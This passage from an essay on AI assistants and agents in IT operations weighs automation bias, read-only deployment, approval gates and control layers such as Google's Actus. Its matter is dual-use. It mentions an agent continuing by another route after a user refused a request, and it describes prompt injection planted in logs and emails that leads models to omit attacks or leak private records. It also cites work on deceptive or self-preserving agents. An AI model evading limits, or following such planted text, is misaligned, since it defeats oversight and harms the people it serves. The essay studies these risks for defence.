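The spokesperson added that a footer identified the author as a bot, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. This is probably true, but people often ask technical questions because they don't know better. The same footer appears under right and wrong answers, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) notes that, according to an employee, other security issues also contributed. Meta said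 nobody had mishandled user data.

A person who follows an AI's advice uses their own account, which may permit almost anything. A wrong recommendation can therefore cause wider damage when a person carries it out than when a tightly restricted agent, such as AWS's, does. Keeping AI read-only removes one source of bad changes, but changes from other sources still need limits.

Links to sources help when the advice rests on a false claim, because the reader can check the source. They help less with side effects. The correct manual page for a permission setting doesn't show who will gain access if someone changes it on a particular system. To catch such side effects, a company could require a second person to approve any change that gives more people access to data, whoever suggested it. The second person may miss the problem too, especially if they rely on the same AI answer.

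### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes them as errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. The Meta employee made an error of commission, while an operator who overlooks an overheating pump because the assistant raised no alert makes an error of omission.

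Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with none, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

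*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated a percentage from tissue images. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these new errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

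The 7% includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice must be higher. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, which may partly explain why the experts changed their minds so rarely.

Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

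These experiments used planted errors, often at a high rate, and the last one used invented patients. A trial in ordinary care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could hardly do better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been badly wrong.

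### When trusting the machine is reasonable

Bono's phishing trial shows why telling people to be more careful may not work. Seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts much more likely to miss malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, but not clearly more likely to flag harmless emails that it had wrongly called malicious. When the agent made that second kind of mistake, 54% of them agreed with it, while 48% of analysts without AI made the same error, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

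The analysts had good reason to trust a "harmless" verdict. Bono had told them that about 95% of these verdicts were correct, and in each analyst's queue 19 of the 20 were. An analyst who simply agreed with all 20 would get 19 right. Analysts without AI recognised 65% of harmless emails and 83% of the malicious ones that the agent had mislabelled, so on the same 20 emails they would get about 13 right:

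19 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.83 ≈ 13.2

The trial gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Agreeing with the AI every time would earn 19 points, and working unaided would earn about 15.7. Working unaided would score higher only if catching the malicious email were worth more than about eight correct clearances. It may well be worth more in a real SOC, but an analyst with a long queue sees every day how much time agreeing saves and may never learn about the missed attack.

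A warning about a particular case may therefore be more useful than general advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can't help when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and a wrong green light might be worse than no light.

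*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact query behind a claim meets this condition, but three paragraphs of plausible reasoning may not. A link doesn't help with errors of omission, because there is no claim to check.

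Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer helps prevent both kinds of error. Because this is slow, a team could reserve it for alerts where a mistake would be serious, or ask only for a quick first guess.

### Eighteen experiments on what happens when automation fails

People who rely on a tool also have to cope when it stops working. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation on tasks such as fault finding and air traffic control. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, or if it took over later stages.

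The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results to rankings and used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. In an experiment that tests three versions of a system, tau is +1 if people do best with the most automated version and worst with the least automated one, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if there is no relationship.

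| Average tau between degree of automation and | All experiments with data | Experiments that went from analysing information to selecting actions |
|---|---|---|
| performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| manual performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed. This trade-off was sharpest between systems that only analysed information and systems that also chose what to do. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of the system's state, so they are better prepared to take over.

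A read-only assistant can fall on either side of this boundary, depending on whether it recommends repairs. If an organisation needs people who can cope without the assistant, the result is a reason to prefer tools that present findings and let the engineer choose the repair.

The −0.90 rests on limited data. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but apparently only two of them measured manual performance after a breakdown. Members of the same research team ran both, and the results, −0.82 and −1, average about −0.9. Tau also reflects only the order of the results, so −0.90 doesn't mean performance fell by 90%. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex work. The evidence for the general trade-off is stronger than the evidence for exactly where it becomes severe.

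The experiments mostly concern people losing track of a system during one task, which is different from losing a skill over several years. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators in industrial plants who depend heavily on AI may, over time, lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding about office work with language models, in which fluent help left people feeling that they understood the material well, although they had learned the least.

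The obvious remedy is to practise without the tool. Suppose five engineers share an on-call rota and handle 20 incidents a month. If they investigate one in ten without AI, each engineer gets a turn about every two and a half months, and the team gives up roughly a tenth of the time that the AI saves. The team would choose minor incidents, since nobody wants to prolong a serious outage for training. Those incidents won't prepare anyone for a rare failure, so the team would also need to rehearse serious incidents on a test system, including cases where the assistant is unavailable or its output is clearly wrong.

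### Accurate reports that disclose private data

A report can do harm even when it is correct and nobody acts on it. Suppose an assistant investigates a strange login and finds in a personnel record that the account's owner is on sick leave, which is evidence that someone else is using the account. If the assistant mentions the sick leave in a ticket that 200 engineers can open, it discloses medical information to people who don't have access to the record.

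When the assistant can read data that its users cannot, its output becomes a way around the permissions on that data. The risk is greater if it also reads text from outsiders, such as customers' emails, because someone could plant an instruction there telling it to include private records in a reply. Read-only credentials don't prevent this, because the assistant only has to read the records and write an answer, as it does in normal use.

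Data collected about people's work can also leak without an assistant disclosing it. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta exposed stored records from a programme that tracked employees' work laptops, including "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". AI assistants produce stored records too. The Kiro agent, for example, keeps a log of every step, which lets engineers check its work. If such a log also keeps the results of each query, it becomes a second copy of whatever the agent has read and needs the same protection as the originals.

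Narrow read access is the most dependable safeguard, since an assistant can't disclose a record it can't open. A company could let the assistant read only data that all recipients of its reports may see, and give it a separate role with wider access for reports that go to a few investigators. It could also have the assistant link to sensitive records instead of copying from them, so that the system holding them checks each reader's permission. In the sick-leave example, the ticket would state only that a personnel record supports the suspicion.

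Both measures have drawbacks. Correlation depends on comparing data from many places, so an assistant without access to personnel records may not notice that the account's owner is away. Even a careful report can reveal sensitive information by combining facts that are harmless separately, and permissions for individual databases can't rule this out.

### Logs that attackers help to write

Read-only access limits what prompt injection through logs can achieve, but an agent that can't change anything can still write a misleading report.

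In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this worked against an assistant that had no tools. They generated artificial logs and planted one of four kinds of text in those that recorded attacks. The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. An attempt succeeded if, for example, the model called the attack harmless, left it out of the summary or recommended doing nothing. They tested each combination of task, kind of text and defence on 120 attack logs.

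| Task | No defence, average success | Strongest defence, average success | Strongest defence, most effective kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | 38% | 16% | 38% |
| classify | 21% | 12% | 33% |
| recommend a response | 21% | 8% | 20% |

Summarisation was the most vulnerable task. Without defences, the most effective kind of text succeeded 96% of the time. Those summaries mostly left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. They rarely called it harmless outright, so software that only looks for a "harmless" label would miss nearly all of them. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that summaries are vulnerable because the model has to decide what matters and what to omit.

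Across all tasks, the defences reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes one kind of text that never worked and another that rarely did. An attacker would presumably avoid both, so the last column is a better guide to the remaining risk.

The study used only GPT-4o mini, an older and small model, so its percentages don't apply to current assistants. Newer models may resist the same text and fail on something else. For example, Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which they based on earlier research, predicted that one kind of text would succeed in 92% of classifications, but GPT-4o mini resisted it every time. GPT-4o mini was also given one log at a time and couldn't search for other evidence. An agent that can search might find traces of the attack elsewhere, but it would also read more text from the attacker.

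The basic defence is to separate data from instructions. In the study, the software labelled each field of the log, and the model's instructions said that the contents were untrusted data. This alone cut the average success rate of attacks to 17.3%, but the rate for summaries fell only from 38% to 31%. The labels don't create a barrier, because the model still processes the instructions and the log together as text. The strongest defence also restricted the model to a fixed set of answers, which prevents it from repeating planted text but not from picking the wrong answer.

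Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend that the assistant cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and that a person review the case before anyone drops it. The reviewer needs to see the original log as well as the summary, with the parts that came from outside clearly marked. A SOC can also keep its conventional detection rules and prevent the assistant from lowering the severity they assign. A planted sentence then can't remove a known attack from the queue, though it may still hide an attack that no rule matches.

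## When is it worth letting the system act?

A read-only system may find a fault in minutes, but the fault continues until someone reads the report and repairs it. With an approval gate, the system can make the repair itself, but only after a person approves it. Without the gate, the system doesn't have to wait, but a person no longer has the chance to stop a mistake before it happens.

### A rule for removing the approval gate

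Suppose an agent can already carry out a certain repair, and a team has to decide whether someone must approve it first. Besides the cost of waiting, the decision depends on three quantities:

- q_a, the chance of a wrong action without human approval
- q_h, the chance of a wrong action with human approval
- L, the loss that a wrong action causes

Without a gate, mistakes cost q_a × L on average. With a gate, they cost q_h × L, and the team also pays for the wait. Removing the gate is therefore cheaper when:

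cost of waiting > (q_a − q_h) × L

The right-hand side is the average loss that approval prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting costs 10,000 dollars, q_a is 5% and q_h is 1%. If a wrong action would cost 500,000, approval prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 500,000 = 20,000, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the agent should wait. If the team can reverse the error for 20,000, approval prevents an average loss of only 800, so the agent should act. The two choices cost the same when L, the cost of a wrong action, is 250,000.

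The agent is equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone can't determine whether to let it act. The time of day can also matter. Suppose an outage costs 500 a minute, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond at night but two minutes in the afternoon. Waiting for approval then costs 10,000 at night and 1,000 in the afternoon. If a wrong action would cost 100,000 and approval prevents an average loss of 4,000, the repair should require approval only during the day.

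This kind of calculation is older than language models. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Approvers can also make two kinds of error. They can approve a wrong repair, or refuse a correct one and prolong the outage. The simple rule leaves out wrong refusals unless the team adds their average cost to the cost of waiting.

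An agent could also apply the rule case by case, using its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. At the final step, the junior should escalate if its chance of being right is below:

senior's chance of being right − (cost of escalating ÷ loss from an error)

This is the same rule rearranged. In the example above, the threshold is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 when an error costs 500,000, and 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 when it costs 20,000. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should escalate in the first case and act in the second. The threshold is higher earlier in a task, because escalating then also saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps.

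This works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that any systematic bias in the estimates raises the expected loss, in a simpler model where the only loss from escalating is a person's time. In that model, if a review counts as a loss of 50 and an error as a loss of 1,000, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. An overconfident agent that estimates 96% when the true figure is 90% will act when it should have asked.

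### The quantities teams rarely know

A team can usually estimate from its own records how much it loses by waiting. It can estimate q_a by comparing the agent's past proposals with the repairs that turned out to be right, but few companies have had enough incidents of each kind for a reliable estimate.

Measuring q_h is harder because a team may never discover which of the proposals it approved were wrong. A low rejection rate could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody read them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting evidence such as how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect. It also describes a more direct test, in which the team inserts materially wrong proposals, blocks them from running, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

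The loss L is probably the easiest quantity to get badly wrong, because rare disasters can dominate the average. Suppose a wrong restart normally costs 20,000, but one in 20 sets off a wider outage that costs 10 million. The average loss is then:

0.95 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 519,000

Approval now prevents an average loss of about 20,800, so the team should keep requiring it. After only ten wrong restarts, a team would have about a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one.

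By contrast, a rough figure for q_a is often good enough. If errors cost no more than 20,000, even an agent that was wrong half the time should act without approval, since approval would prevent a loss of only 9,800. A team with little time would therefore gain more from limiting the damage an action can cause than from measuring the agent's accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

### How Google limits AI Operator

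Google's AI Operator repairs minor incidents alone but needs approval for critical operations, even though delay does the most harm in a serious outage. This fits the rule if the possible harm from a wrong action grows faster than the harm from waiting as operations become more critical. That seems likely, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for either.

AI Operator cannot run a repair directly. It has to send each request to a separate control service called Actus, which handles it in several steps:

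1. Actus offers a limited list of tools, such as one for draining traffic and one for adding capacity.
2. It turns the agent's request into a specific plan.
3. It tests the plan with a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way at the same time.
4. If the risk score is high or the production system is behaving abnormally, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to an engineer for approval.
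5. After the action, it checks whether the change succeeded.

The risk assessment can take account of other releases in progress, active incidents and the time of day, so Actus could allow a drain at a quiet time but refer the same drain to an engineer during a regional peak.

These checks do more to limit the damage from wrong actions than to prevent them. Actus can establish that there is enough spare capacity to drain a cell, but not that the cell is causing the errors. If AI Operator misidentifies the faulty cell, a harmless drain can pass every check while users continue to see errors. AI Operator then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. The delay may be acceptable for a minor incident. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the case is outside its safe limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts the history of its investigation.

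Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or stop all agents from acting without approval. This is useful in a complex outage, when several agents could interfere with each other. But each time engineers withdraw autonomy, they get more approval requests when they are already busy, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how long those requests wait.

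AI Operator's permission to act alone depends on its record in tests, so the reference answers need to be correct. When an engineer declares an incident over, software suggests which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google then grades the agent against the result, which it calls "Golden" data. This saves a lot of tedious work, but a tired engineer could accept a wrong suggestion as easily as a wrong proposal, which would make the agent's grades wrong too.

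All of this is Google's account of its own system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues include an example in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause and failed to repair the fault, but they don't report how often its unsupervised repairs are wrong or how often Actus intervenes. This makes their evidence less persuasive than their design. A smaller company couldn't copy the thousands of test incidents, but it could adopt the dry runs, the short list of permitted repairs and the off switch.

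### A survey of 330 IT professionals

Many organisations now say they let AI do more than report. Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about how they use AI in networking decisions. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* gives the results:

| Use of AI in networking | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| alerts only | 1.2% |
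| recommendations only | 10% |
| recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
| autonomous actions | 28.5% |

Laliberte said his earlier surveys usually found about 20% using AI for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. As he describes them, those surveys had no separate category for automation that a person triggers, so the fall in "recommendations only" from 60% to 10% may be largely due to a change in the question. The rise in autonomous action from 20% to 28.5% is much smaller but easier to interpret, and most respondents still have a person start the repair.

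The main barrier to autonomous action was "trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology", which 59.7% of respondents chose. That answer combines lack of trust with lack of time. An organisation that hasn't had time to test an agent may be ready to let it act in a few months, while one that has tested it and found it unreliable may not.

A survey of stated use can't show how much the AI does. Someone whose AI restarts a wireless access point and someone whose AI reroutes a data centre's traffic would both count as using autonomous actions. It also can't show how often those actions are wrong, or whether respondents know how their products are configured. For example, an administrator might not realise that Azure SRE Agent's incident plans act alone by default.

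The answers also depend on the wording. Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* draws on a survey of 200 technology executives. *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*, by Nispel, the company's head of AI engineering, reports that 89% of leaders would trust agents to take specific, narrow actions without human oversight, but only 10% would allow fully autonomous decision-making. Extreme Networks sells networking products that use AI, so it benefits if customers seem ready for them. Still, the two answers are consistent with each other and with the rule, because a narrow action usually risks a smaller loss.

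Some organisations may later withdraw the autonomy they give agents. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. Gartner doesn't explain how it reached the 40% figure, so it deserves little weight. Gartner's advice is sounder. It recommends that organisations judge an agent's ability to act separately from the access they grant it, instead of treating every agent as either locked down or fully trusted.

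### Will tools become agents?

A broader version of this disagreement began over AI far more capable than any available at the time. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky argued that researchers who worried about such AI had neglected a safer option, which he called "tool" AI. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing an institute that studied AI risks.

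Karnofsky argues that software can choose an action in one step and carry it out in another. A program first calculates which action would best serve some aim, given its data. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" displays it, with its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the best, but the driver decides where to go. As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the second, even if the first becomes extremely intelligent. Karnofsky thought such a tool would be very useful and far safer than an agent, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

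Operational products support his claim that the steps can be separated. AWS sold an agent that investigated incidents before it gave the agent tools to repair them. But the steps are also easy to join. In Azure SRE Agent, an administrator can do so with a permission and a mode setting.

Investigation agents fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool less neatly. His tool works with a fixed set of data, or collects more through a limited set of safe actions. The Kiro agent chooses each query in response to the last result, so it behaves like an agent while it investigates and resembles a tool only when it reports. Karnofsky did expect people to give tools more freedom to collect data by dropping particular human review steps once the tools clearly worked as intended. Google now does something similar with repairs, where a mistake can do more harm.

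The evidence gives less support to the idea that a display is safe. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first. Even without deception, that can cause harm if someone follows the answer, as the Meta employee did.

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will be under constant pressure to become agents. His first argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed, and a competitor that removes the person can go faster still. Similarly, faster diagnosis can save only limited time when people must still make the repair.

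This pressure is strong where waiting does serious harm and weak where hurrying gains nothing. The rise in autonomous networking fits Gwern's prediction. But a plant with 30 days' warning of a generator failure can easily wait for an engineer, and in the English X-ray trial most of the delay came after the report, so removing the human reader would have saved little time. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

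Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns more if it can choose its data, decide how long to compute and run experiments. Cloud-OpsBench gives this some support, since GLM-5.1 found more causes when its software led it to make more queries. But those queries needed only read access, so a read-only investigator already has much of the advantage he describes. The main difference is that it can't run experiments that change the system.

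Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. In the rule's terms, q_h had risen above q_a, so requiring human approval made results worse whatever the stakes. Chess players could discover this because every game has a result, but an operations team can discover it only by recording what happened after each approval and refusal.

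Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more detailed design for AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To keep its predictions from influencing events, it could answer as if it did not exist. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to assist scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

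This proposal goes further than a read-only deployment, which restricts a model's access without changing the model itself. The same model could act if someone gave it different credentials. Bengio and colleagues are concerned about agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. Read-only credentials would only partly protect against such an agent, because its reports could still influence the people who read them.

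Their paper is a research plan, so it can't show how well such a guardrail would work. Like that guardrail, Actus keeps the check separate from the agent that proposes the action, but it relies on fixed rules about things like capacity, which are much easier to test than a general estimate of harm. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA's separate reviewers did better than agents that reviewed their own verdicts, but they never corrected a verdict that wrongly dismissed an attack, so separation doesn't guarantee that a check will catch the most serious mistakes. A guardrail that estimates probabilities would also be vulnerable to the problem in *Act or Escalate?*, because it would let through actions it should have blocked if its estimates were systematically too low.

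### Approval when there are too many requests

Gwern predicted that people would check a tool's answers less as they came to trust it, and would eventually approve them without review. The best evidence for this comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which they kept from running. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

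This greatly affects the value of a gate. Suppose again that 5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a wrong action costs 500,000 and waiting costs 10,000. In the original example, reviewers caught 80% of the wrong actions.

| Share of wrong actions that reviewers catch | Chance of a wrong action with approval (q_h) | Average loss that approval prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 20,000 |
| 17% | 4.15% | 4,250 |
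| 13.6% | 4.32% | 3,400 |
| 5% | 4.75% | 1,250 |

At all three rates from the experiment, approval saves less than the wait costs. But people who approve without reading also approve quickly, and if waiting cost only 1,000, even the weakest gate in the table would be worth keeping. Where a gate costs more than it saves, the team can improve it or take away the agent's write access instead of letting the agent act alone.

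The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for live operations. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment where a destructive command couldn't harm their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

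An on-call engineer who sees four proposed repairs a month is also in a different position from a programmer who sees 50 requests in one session. There is fairly strong evidence that people approve routine permission requests as a formality when they get many of them, but it is weak evidence about how they handle rare, serious repairs. For those, the greater danger may be time pressure, which can make an engineer approve the first proposal of the month without reading it.

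Approval prompts can fail because there are too many of them or because they tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the action went through automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what that code is.

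*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. This matters when past approvals are used as a reason to grant a product more autonomy, as Microsoft advises for Azure SRE Agent. If people have approved a repair 30 times without reading it, the record is almost no evidence about the agent. Refusals can be uninformative too. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

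One remedy is to ask users for approval less often, with each request covering a larger decision. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people engage with a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. An agent may depart from the plan after it is approved, so software still has to check each action against the plan.

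Another remedy is to ask only about risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that this was the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, but found no production system that used it. By Google's description, Actus comes close, since it sends a request to an engineer when the risk rises. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and only ten are hard to reverse, a reviewer who sees those ten has time to examine them. The prompt can also help by showing what an action will affect and whether anyone can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

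None of these changes guarantees that people will read what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approval is a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate. A team can check for this by planting a few wrong proposals each month. The team can also use the results to estimate how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it needs to calculate q_h.
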